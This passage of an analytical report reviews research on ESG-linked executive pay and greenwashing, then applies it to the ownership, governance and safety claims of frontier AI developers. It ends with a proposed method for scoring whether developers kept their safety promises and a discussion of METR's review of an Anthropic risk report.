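| Emissions fall by only 5% | $27,000 | 0.27% |
| Emissions do not fall | $54,000 | 0.54% |
| Emissions do not fall, but the board pays anyway | $0 | 0% |
| The profit part pays 95% instead of 100% | $54,000 | 0.54% |
| The share price is 1% lower (if the award is all in shares) | $72,000 | 0.72% |

This executive loses no more pay from missing the emissions target completely than from a slightly disappointing profit. If buying cleaner equipment would lower the payout on profit by more than five percentage points, the executive earns more by not buying it.

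With a 15% weight, about the average for S&P 500 companies that put ESG targets in the annual bonus, the loss would be $270,000, or 2.7% of total pay. An executive would notice that, but a 4% fall in the share price would have a larger effect. Even a small weight also puts emissions on the agenda at board meetings, though a board can do that without a bonus target by asking for a report.

### Smaller gaps and lower emissions

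*Aligning Pay With Purpose* (Eliwa, Saleh and Ahmed, 2025) comes closest to measuring greenwashing. It covers 36,055 company-years from 40 countries between 2005 and 2023. Companies that tied executive pay to ESG had a smaller gap between ESG disclosure and ESG performance, and the difference was larger where they also had a CSR committee. The result held when the researchers compared similar companies and when they used a method meant to rule out reverse causation.

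This result is less impressive because ESG-linked pay was associated with less overstatement but possibly with more greenhushing. Eliwa and Saleh found the same pattern in their earlier study of women directors, which used Refinitiv's ratings. Michaely and colleagues avoid those ratings because Refinitiv counts ESG-linked pay as an input. If the pay study also uses them, a company could narrow its measured gap just by adding an ESG clause to the chief executive's contract.

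The study also records only whether a company has ESG-linked pay, not how rigorous the targets are, as Mirova's *Aligning Pay With Purpose*, a summary of the research, points out. Apple's optional adjustment and Xcel's $1.89 million would count the same.

Cohen and colleagues avoid part of the rating problem by looking at emissions. They used 2011–2020 data on 4,395 companies in 21 countries and gave each company its own baseline. Having an ESG target of any kind in executive pay made no significant difference to the yearly change in a company's direct emissions (those from sites it owns or controls). But companies with a target for carbon specifically cut their emissions significantly more.

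The regression tested nine kinds of target, including safety, diversity and corporate culture, and only the carbon target had a significant link with emissions. Chance would produce at least one link this strong in nine tests only about 4% of the time. The carbon target is also the one that ought to affect emissions. If well-run companies simply had more ESG targets and lower emissions, some of the other eight should have shown a link too. The size of the cut is unclear because the published table gives it as 0.77 tonnes, which would be trivial for a large company, so the unit is presumably mislabelled.

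The same companies' ESG ratings are less consistent. When companies adopted ESG pay, their ratings from one agency did not change and their ratings from two others rose, though one of those increases was significant only at the 10% level. For companies with carbon targets, ratings from one agency rose and ratings from another fell. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their performance results are not statistically strong, but they reject the idea that ESG pay is mere window-dressing.

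### Small weights and easy targets

Efing et al. (2025), in *How Much is Executive Pay Really Driven by ESG?*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They studied the contracts and payouts of 674 executives at 73 large European companies between 2013 and 2020. By 2020 about 60% of the executives had an ESG term in their pay, but most of these terms were discretionary. Binding ESG targets made up only 2% to 5% of incentive pay.

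The team's own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?*, reports how much each kind of metric contributed to the variation in executives' short-term bonuses. Binding financial and other non-ESG metrics accounted for 87%, and binding ESG metrics for 1%. This sounds like a sign that the ESG targets were easy, but a small weight would be enough to produce it. If a metric with a 5% weight varied as much as the other 95% of the bonus, and independently of it, it would account for only about 0.3% of the variance:

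0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.003

Badawi and Bartlett provide better evidence on how difficult the targets are to meet. They read the pay reports that S&P 500 companies published for their 2023 shareholder meetings and recorded whether each company had met the targets in its annual bonus plan.

| Result | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 76% | 44% |
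| Missed some | 21% | 33% |
| Missed all | 2% | 22% |

Companies were about nine times as likely to miss all their financial targets as all their ESG targets. A single poor year for profits could explain some of this difference, but Michaely and colleagues found a similar success rate for 2021, when over 70% of American companies with environmental or social targets met all of them.

High success rates could mean that the targets were easy or that executives worked hard to meet them. The failures are more informative. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed a safety target, usually an injury rate that they must report to the US government. EOG Resources, an oil and gas company, beat its targets for methane, flaring and oil spills but missed the one for injuries. Executives seem to fail more often when the target is a number that someone else can check. However,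 failures were most common at energy companies and utilities, which may set more targets and so have more chances to miss one.

Badawi and Bartlett suspect that weak oversight lets managers choose comfortable targets. In line with this, a company with ten percentage points more votes against its pay plan was 4.4 points more likely to have met all its ESG targets, and there was no such link for financial targets. But the chief executive's voting power and a standard index of entrenchment made no detectable difference. According to the study's abstract, companies with ESG pay face more opposition from shareholders, but its table shows slightly less. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2026), in *Beyond ESG*, note that shareholder dissent has grown alongside the number of pay metrics, but that doesn't show that the metrics caused it.

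### A null result that is hard to read

Loaiza and Probst (2026), in *Rewarding Green Goals*, tested whether giving chief executives an environmental bonus affected direct emissions at 512 companies in 23 countries between 2015 and 2024. They compared companies that introduced a bonus with similar companies that did not. Because companies choose whether to adopt one, they also used two other methods intended to account for that choice. One predicts adoption from what other companies in the same country were doing. The other, for American companies, uses a European Union reporting law that covers firms with European subsidiaries. The figures below are their estimates converted into percentages.

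| Method | Estimated change in emissions | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard comparison with similar companies | −7% | −14% to 0% |
| The same, corrected for different adoption dates | −12% | −27% to +7% |
| Adoption predicted from other companies | −13% | −49% to +50% |
| Adoption predicted from the EU law | −34% | Too wide to be useful |

Loaiza and Probst rightly prefer the corrected comparison to the standard one, which can use companies that have already adopted a bonus as a benchmark for those that adopt later. They found no reliable effect, but their figures don't support their conclusion that any effect is small and that statistical uncertainty is not hiding a larger one. A 12% cut in emissions would be well worth having, and the range includes cuts of more than a quarter.

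Most of the ESG metrics in executive pay plans were qualitative, such as "advancing the sustainability strategy", and only a minority of companies set numerical targets. In a sample of 50 companies, the part tied to environmental targets was usually tiny compared with the rest of the chief executive's pay. American plans were mostly annual, although cutting emissions often takes years. Companies said that their boards understood climate issues, but directors had mostly learned about them as managers, and few had technical training in measuring emissions.

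### Different plans, different results

Michaely and colleagues come closest to explaining why these studies disagree. They used software to screen 52,690 pay reports from American companies between 2006 and 2021, then read about 30,000 of them by hand. They call a target explicit if it is a measurable quantity and a formula links it to pay, and implicit otherwise. This is stricter than Efing's definition of binding, which requires only a weight set in advance. Microsoft's 10% weight for culture, diversity and sustainability would be binding for Efing but implicit for Michaely and colleagues.

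Companies with explicit emissions targets in their executive pay plans emitted about 20% less greenhouse gas relative to their size. Companies with implicit emissions targets did no better than companies with none. Separating plans with explicit targets from those with implicit ones removes most of the disagreement.

| Study | Plans | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliwa, Saleh and Ahmed | Any ESG pay | Gap between disclosure and performance | Smaller |
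| Cohen and colleagues | Any ESG pay | Change in direct emissions | No clear difference |
| Cohen and colleagues | Carbon target | Change in direct emissions | Larger cuts |
| Michaely and colleagues | Explicit emissions target | Emissions relative to size | About 20% lower |
| Michaely and colleagues | Implicit emissions target | Emissions relative to size | No improvement |
| Loaiza and Probst | Any environmental bonus, mostly vague | Direct emissions | Unclear |

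If only a few companies in a sample have explicit targets, even a 20% cut at those companies would barely change the average. Loaiza and Probst's result is therefore compatible with explicit targets working well.

Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that ESG targets inflate executive pay. Michaely and colleagues found that chief executives with implicit, hard-to-measure targets were paid 6.4% more, with no better performance to justify it. Those with explicit targets were not paid more.

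Explicit targets may not have caused the whole 20%. Fewer than 1% of the American companies used them for emissions, so the estimate depends on a small group. Companies may also choose targets they already expect to meet, as when a utility that plans to close its coal plants promises its chief executive a bonus for lower emissions. Michaely and colleagues found that companies' scores improved only after they introduced pay tied to environmental or social performance. This suggests that scores weren't already rising, but the companies could still have planned the improvements beforehand, and the researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect. Efing found that binding targets are most common in energy, utilities and heavy industry, where cutting energy use also saves money, so these companies might have cut emissions anyway.

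A company can also meet an emissions target without helping the climate. Its emissions relative to its size can fall while its total emissions rise, and its direct emissions fall when it pays a supplier to do the polluting work. Michaely and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li that found that companies with climate-linked pay outsourced more of their emissions. *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance*, published in the Review of Finance, describes the broader concern that executives will improve the metric without improving the outcome.

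Michaely and colleagues found that implicit schemes could also work for targets that are hard to measure. But their evidence for this comes from ratings, and one of the targets was social reporting itself. Companies with an implicit target for social reporting had reporting scores 19% higher than companies without one. Paying executives for reporting widens the gap between what a company reports and what it does, unless its conduct improves as well.

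Vague ESG targets may also weaken the financial incentives in an executive's contract. *How ESG Pay Metrics Change CEO Incentives* (Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examines 735 American companies between 2008 and 2023. Before companies added ESG metrics, a 1% rise in the share price was worth about $23,500 to an executive through the financial part of the pay plan. Afterwards it was worth about $4,600 less. The drop was largest where the ESG goals were numerous or loosely defined, and it nearly vanished where they were measurable. Agarwal and colleagues regard the drop as a sensible way to make room for a new task. But if nobody can measure the new task, shareholders have accepted weaker financial incentives without being able to tell what they gained in return.

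### Telling a real incentive from a decorative one

American companies describe their targets in the "Compensation Discussion and Analysis" section of the annual proxy statement, and many European companies publish a separate pay report. An assessor can usually answer most of these questions in less than an hour.

| Question | Real incentive | Decorative incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target match the claim? | A climate claim and an emissions target | A climate claim and a target for staff training |
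| How much would a complete miss cost? | Several per cent of total pay | Less than 1%, or an amount nobody can calculate |
| What does the company measure? | Tonnes, spills or injuries | Ratings, reports or "progress" |
| Who can check the result? | A regulator or outside auditor | Only the company |
| How hard is the target? | Published in advance and better than the recent trend | Secret, or close to last year's result |
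| Can the board pay anyway? | No, or only with a published reason | Yes |
| How long does it run? | As long as the work takes | One year, for a goal decades away |
| Who has the target? | Also the managers who run the plants | Only the most visible executives |
| Has anyone ever lost money? | Yes, after a miss | Never |

The first test is whether the pay target covers the same issue as the company's claim, because a plan can pass every other test and still be irrelevant to that claim. For example, Astec's injury target is precise and binding, but it doesn't support any of the company's claims about its carbon emissions.

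The Tübingen team found that heads of human resources were no more likely than chief executives to have workforce targets, and that chief technology officers often had fewer environmental targets than their chief executives. This is strange because a company trying to change its conduct would presumably give the targets to the people who can meet them.

Xcel's plan does well on size, metric and formula, since $1.89 million depended on a measured cut in carbon dioxide. An assessor would still want to know how much of the cut the company had already planned. Apple's adjustment fails on the formula alone, because the committee could leave the bonus unchanged whatever happened.

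An ESG clause in a pay plan should not by itself change the estimated probability of greenwashing. A large, binding target for measured conduct justifies a reduction, but only for claims about what the target measures. That reduction should be moderate because the emissions studies did not examine what the companies said, and a company with lower emissions can still exaggerate. If a company advertises its ESG-linked pay as proof of commitment and the plan fails most of these tests, the assessor should count the advertisement itself as a misleading claim.

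## How frontier AI developers are owned, governed and led

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many public claims about safety. Outsiders find these even harder to check than claims about emissions, because the company holds most of the evidence. A *cosmetic safety claim* is a public statement about AI safety that overstates what the developer does or has achieved. No study appears to have tested which company characteristics predict such claims, so the greenwashing findings are the closest evidence available, and most of them are weak even for the companies they cover.

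The table compares six developers as of December 2026. "Not public" marks facts that a private company does not publish. "None reported" means that press coverage of a listed company mentions none, although its full filings might.

| Developer | Finances | Control | Committee that can stop a release | Known conditions on chief executive's pay | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Small operating loss, large recent share sale | Founders have 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | Unclear | Staying at the company; the share listing | Dario Amodei, co-founder, since 2021 |
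| OpenAI | Full accounts not public; relies on outside investors | A non-profit foundation appoints every director | Yes, at the foundation | Not public | Sam Altman, co-founder, since 2019 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Very profitable | Two founders have most votes | None reported | No safety target reported | Sundar Pichai, hired, since 2019 |
| Meta | Very profitable | Founder has most votes | None reported | No safety target reported | Mark Zuckerberg, founder, since 2004 |
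| SpaceX (AI division) | Listed in June 2026 | Founder has most votes | None reported | Market value, a Mars colony, data centres in space | Elon Musk, founder, since 2002 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not public | Not public in detail | Not public | Not public | Liang Wenfeng, founder, since 2023 |

### Size and visibility

Anthropic was worth more than $1.5 trillion at its closing share price on 20 November, but it had only about 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart in *Anthropic*. Greenwashing studies usually measure size by assets or sales, and few of the companies they cover have grown that fast. A tenfold increase in staff could widen the gap between policy and practice without anyone meaning to deceive, because procedures that 300 people followed informally may not work for 3,000.

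Among large listed companies, size barely affects whether claims are misleading, but it makes accusations much more likely. Alphabet and Meta will therefore face more accusations than a small developer with an equally honest record.

A company's reputation for a particular kind of harm seems to affect selective disclosure more than its size does. Marquis and Toffel found that heavy polluters disclosed less selectively, especially in countries where civil society could scrutinise them. AI developers are now well known for the risks of their models, which should discourage selective disclosure in the same way. The comparison is loose because Marquis and Toffel had an outside estimate of each company's environmental damage, and nobody has a similar estimate for AI risk. Any deterrent is also likely to be weaker for DeepSeek, since Chinese campaigners and journalists have less freedom to challenge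 a company.

### Losses and the need for capital

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's amended share prospectus. The company had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

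Most of that money is not due for years. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the amount due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November initial public offering (IPO) and a concurrent private share sale, enough to cover the year's commitments 1.7 times before counting any revenue. It will need either fast growth or more capital later.

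Some of that capital comes with conditions. AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD has paid half. A safety decision that slowed deployment could therefore delay the rest of the money. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

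OpenAI also relies on outside investors, but it is not listed and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders know less about how soon it will need more money. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits, and Google had enough to spare to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale. Liang founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang also co-founded.

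The size–age index doesn't suit these companies. It would give Anthropic a score of about −3.2 and Alphabet −4.0, which makes Anthropic look more financially constrained only because Alphabet listed 22 years earlier. Expected spending and the date of the next fundraising are more informative.

There is good evidence that a shortage of money makes companies pollute more, and weaker evidence that it makes them exaggerate. If the same holds for AI, a developer that needs outside capital is more likely to cut safety work that earns no revenue while leaving its published commitments in place. This concern applies more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Alphabet and Meta. The motive to exaggerate is also strongest just before a company raises money, so Anthropic's safety claims from the months before its listing deserve more scrutiny than most.

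### Founders' votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, estimates that each founder owns between 1.4% and 1.5% of Anthropic, or about 10% for all seven. The control wedge, the gap between their voting power and their ownership stake, is therefore at least 40 percentage points, and slightly wider because the founders' ordinary shares also carry votes.

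The gap between the founders' voting power and their share of the profits could grow, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That would leave the seven with about 2% of the profits and the same 50.1% of the votes. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, founders can give away as much as 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven did so, they would together bear about 0.2% of any loss that a false claim caused shareholders. They would also gain very little from a claim that raised the share price, so the pledge weakens one motive for exaggeration as well as one deterrent. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, reports that the pledge is not legally binding and that Amodei can vote the shares that others give to two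 charity funds.

The founders' control has no end date and lapses only if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Anthropic therefore differs from Meta and SpaceX, where one person decides. Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes and less than 15% of its shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. These figures imply a wedge between votes and shares of at least 35 points. *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses* (Scott, 2026) reports that Musk has majority control of SpaceX. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, but neither is chief executive.

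Founder control is too common among technology companies to distinguish any of these developers. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

The greenwashing findings don't show whether dual-class companies greenwash more or less than others, because nobody seems to have compared these companies' claims with their conduct. Ordinary shareholders could not force Anthropic to correct a false claim. The company warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

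Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are in the same position. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. The long-term institutions that Cepêda and colleagues linked to less overstatement were mostly investors such as pension funds, which could vote. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing capacity, and Google also competes with it. They know far more about AI than a pension fund, but they have commercial reasons not to embarrass a customer. No greenwashing study covers shareholders like these.

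### A trust and a foundation that appoint directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic explains in its account of its governance that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the people their decisions affect. Each company has therefore added a separate body that chooses directors. Foundations also control some ordinary companies, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but none of the greenwashing studies examines such companies separately.

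Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they influence safety mainly through the directors they elect.

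Trustees with no shares gain nothing when an exaggerated claim raises the share price. However, they are outsiders who depend on the company for information, which is one reason independent directors may fail to spot greenwashing. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), says this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

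The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty by October. That left three trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken any tie between the two groups.

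The founders may be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that they can if employees support them. Employees hold a class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters. The greenwashing studies include nothing like a staff vote on company oversight either. Such a vote could protect honest claims if employees know when the company is exaggerating, but most of them also own shares or hope to.

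The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. OpenAI set out this arrangement in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. But the foundation also owns 26% of the business, so it has more money for charity when OpenAI's value rises. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

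OpenAI's history shows that employees and investors can defeat a board that has the legal right to act. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that the cause of the dismissal was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show how a board would handle a dangerous model.

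Greenwashing research therefore cannot show whether a trust or a foundation makes cosmetic safety claims more or less likely. For now, an assessor should give neither company credit for its structure alone. Signs that a structure works would include the trust removing a director, or a company correcting a claim because its foundation objected.

### Directors, committees and the power to stop a release

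Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. Two of its six directors in October were founders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. A third, Yasmin Razavi, works for the investment firm Spark Capital. The three trust appointees were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell.

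The share of independent directors hardly predicts greenwashing, so these numbers are weak evidence about whether Anthropic is honest. Relevant expertise predicts greenwashing better, and none of the three trust appointees is an AI researcher. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. That kind of board may notice a conflict of interest but miss a badly designed safety test.

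OpenAI has the safety committee with the strongest formal powers. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and can require changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning researcher who sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, also a machine-learning researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

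However, the committee has to step in to use this power. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal staff group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee that hears about a problem late, or only through managers, might never use its veto. Aprill says it is hard to know how well a company like this is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

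It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic's management must approve a model release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on releases. The board can still intervene, as any board can, but an assessor cannot assume that it reviewed a particular model.

The findings on sustainability committees only weakly support OpenAI's arrangement, because no study has measured the effect of expertise or a veto. The committee's reported powers also cover models and safety procedures, while cosmetic safety claims are made in public statements. The committee could therefore block every dangerous release without reviewing what the company publishes about its safety tests.

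### Pay and personal wealth

Amodei's pay for 2025 was $17,958,298, according to Dina. Most of it was shares and options, and $2.7 million was for personal security. His salary has since risen to $1.4 million. Gerut reports that his newer share awards pay out over several years if he stays at the company, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) adds that they depend partly on the listing. None of these accounts describes any pay that depends on safety.

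Tying Amodei's pay to a safety target would hardly affect him, because he owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the 20 November price of $88.91. If the board had made 15% of his 2025 pay depend on safety, missing the target completely would have cost him $2.7 million. He loses the same amount when the share price falls by just over one cent. Even if he gave away 80% of his shares, a six-cent fall would be enough to lose him that much.

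The same is true of Zuckerberg and Musk, whose fortunes are also mostly in shares. The studies of ESG-linked pay mainly cover hired executives, whose bonuses are a larger part of their wealth, so the results apply better to Pichai and to managers below the top. Pichai received $10.9 million for 2025, of which $8.8 million was for security, according to Reuters. Including changes in the value of shares he has yet to receive, the figure was $213.9 million, so the share price also matters a great deal to him.

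Before SpaceX listed, it awarded Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two parts, with unusually specific targets. Both parts depend on the company's market value, and one also requires a human colony on Mars, while the other requires data centres in space. None of these targets supports a claim about AI safety, and the one for data centres rewards more computing.

No developer in the table is known to tie its chief executive's pay to a binding safety target, so pay does not help distinguish them. The lack of such a target is not a warning sign when the chief executive is a founder who would barely notice it. It would be more useful to know whether the managers who run safety testing lose money when a test is late or badly done.

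### Founders as chief executives

Founders run five of the six companies. The exception is Alphabet, though DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still leads its AI laboratory. The greenwashing studies do not support any prediction about founders or long tenure.

Career horizon is hard to apply to frontier AI developers because few founders plan to retire and many AI safety commitments concern the next model, which may be only months away. The executive who makes such a commitment will usually still be in charge when it falls due, unlike one who sets an emissions target for 2050.

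### Predicted directions

| Feature | Where it applies | Predicted cosmetic safety claims | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | Most clearly Alphabet and Meta | No direction, but more accusations | Moderate, for large listed companies |
| Public attention to the specific harm | All, probably less in China | Fewer | Weak, because outsiders have few figures to check |
| Heavy need for outside capital | OpenAI and Anthropic | More | Weak for exaggeration, good for worse conduct |
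| Founders' votes far exceed their stake | Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | No direction | No direct study |
| Independent directors | Varies | Slightly fewer | Very weak |
| Expert committee that can stop a release | OpenAI | Slightly fewer | Mostly judgement |
| No known safety target in chief executive's pay | All | No direction | Studies cover mainly hired executives |
| Founder as chief executive, or long tenure | All except Alphabet for founders | No direction | No direct study of founders |
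| Trust or foundation that appoints directors | Anthropic, OpenAI | No direction | No counterpart |
| Suppliers as large shareholders without votes | Anthropic | No direction | No counterpart |
| Employees who vote on governance | Anthropic | No direction | No counterpart |

The need for capital is the only characteristic that both differs between the developers and has much evidence behind it, and even this should change an estimate only a little. If an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a safety claim is cosmetic, and increases the odds by 30% because the developer is losing money and has to raise more, the chance becomes about 25%. For OpenAI, the assessor might be justified in reversing some of that increase if there were evidence that the safety committee sees test results before a release and has sent a model back.

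## Comparing AI developers' safety claims with their conduct

Testing these predictions requires a measure of how far each developer's safety claims exceed its conduct, and none exists yet. Greenwashing researchers usually subtract a rating of conduct from a rating of disclosure, but there is no rating of AI developers' conduct that most experts accept. It would be better to start by checking whether developers kept individual promises.

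### Scoring promises

An assessor first lists a developer's promises, with the date and exact wording of each. The list includes only promises that someone could tell whether the developer had kept. It would include "we will publish the results of biological weapons tests before we release a model" but not "we take safety seriously". Once a promise falls due, the assessor gives it one of three scores.

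| Score | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Kept | Published results or a qualified outsider confirm that the developer did what it promised |
| Broken | The deadline has passed and the evidence shows that the developer did not do it |
| Unverifiable | The evidence is missing or secret, or consists only of the developer's word |

Each promise concerns a hazard, such as biological weapons or theft of the model. The assessor weights each hazard by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm would be without safeguards. If the weights took safeguards into account, a developer could reduce a hazard's weight by claiming to have it under control. Promises about the same hazard share its weight, so a developer can't improve its score by making many easy promises about one hazard.

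An unverifiable promise could turn out to be either kept or broken, so the result is a range:

smallest gap = weight of broken promises

largest gap = weight of broken promises + weight of unverifiable promises

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it before it is due. The assessor should therefore keep withdrawn promises on the list and report their weight separately.

### A developer that reports on nine hazards out of ten

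Suppose a developer looks open because it reports on nine of ten hazards, but it leaves out model theft, which carries 55% of the total severity. The nine reported hazards carry the other 45%, so Marquis and Toffel's formula for selective disclosure gives 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, which is high.

The developer has also made one promise about each hazard.

| Hazards | Share of severity | Score |
|---|---|---|
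| Seven of the reported hazards | 35% | Kept |
| One reported hazard | 5% | Broken |
| One reported hazard | 5% | Unverifiable |
| Theft of the model | 55% | Unverifiable |

The developer could truthfully advertise that it has kept seven of its ten promises and that outsiders have caught it breaking only one. But the gap, weighted by severity, is between 5% and 65%. If an outside inspector confirmed that the developer had kept its promise about theft, the range would shrink to 5% to 10%, and if the inspector found that it had not, the range would be 60% to 65%. Either way, that one confidential inspection would reduce the uncertainty about the gap more than all nine published reports.

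The weights are the weakest part of the method. Marquis and Toffel could use a data provider's estimate of what a tonne of each pollutant costs society, but no such estimate exists for a hazard that has never caused a disaster. If theft, the missing hazard, has weight w, the selective disclosure score is 0.9 − (1 − w) = w − 0.1. An assessor who gives theft a weight of 20% gets a score of 0.1, while one who gives it 70% gets 0.6. Assessors should publish their weights before reading a developer's reports and show how the score changes with other weights.

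### Outside audits and grades

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing work to this method. It audits sixteen companies that made eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

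A company gets a zero if it did nothing, or if it did everything but published no proof, so these scores don't mean that the average company broke 47% of its promises. The commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had an average score of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Under the method above, the other 83% would be broken or unverifiable, and the audit doesn't show which. Because the audit mostly measures disclosure, subtracting its scores from another measure of disclosure would repeat the main mistake of the peer-relative greenwashing score.

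The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what developers do. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No developer scored above a D+ for preparing to control far more capable AI. The same three developers had led the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025), but this only weakly confirms the ranking because the two editions share most of their indicators and reviewers.

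The index also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The institute states that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The five developers that answered its survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, this would happen once in 126 times. Careful developers may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers evidence they can reward, and it is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is a policy position and not a safety practice.

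The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for finding cosmetic claims. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a dangerous threshold. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Under the method above, these pledges would count as withdrawn. One reviewer also accused developers of "safety-washing" for presenting their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

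OpenAI said in its survey answers that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A developer could therefore keep a promise to test every model before release while thousands of its staff were already using an untested one, so the exact wording of such promises matters.

### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has compared some of Anthropic's public claims with the company's private data. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from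 the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its amended share prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future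 models.

The August sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but it was selective, because it gave readers the reassuring reading of an uncertain estimate and left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. This gap is small compared with Volkswagen's, and smaller still because METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk. However, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

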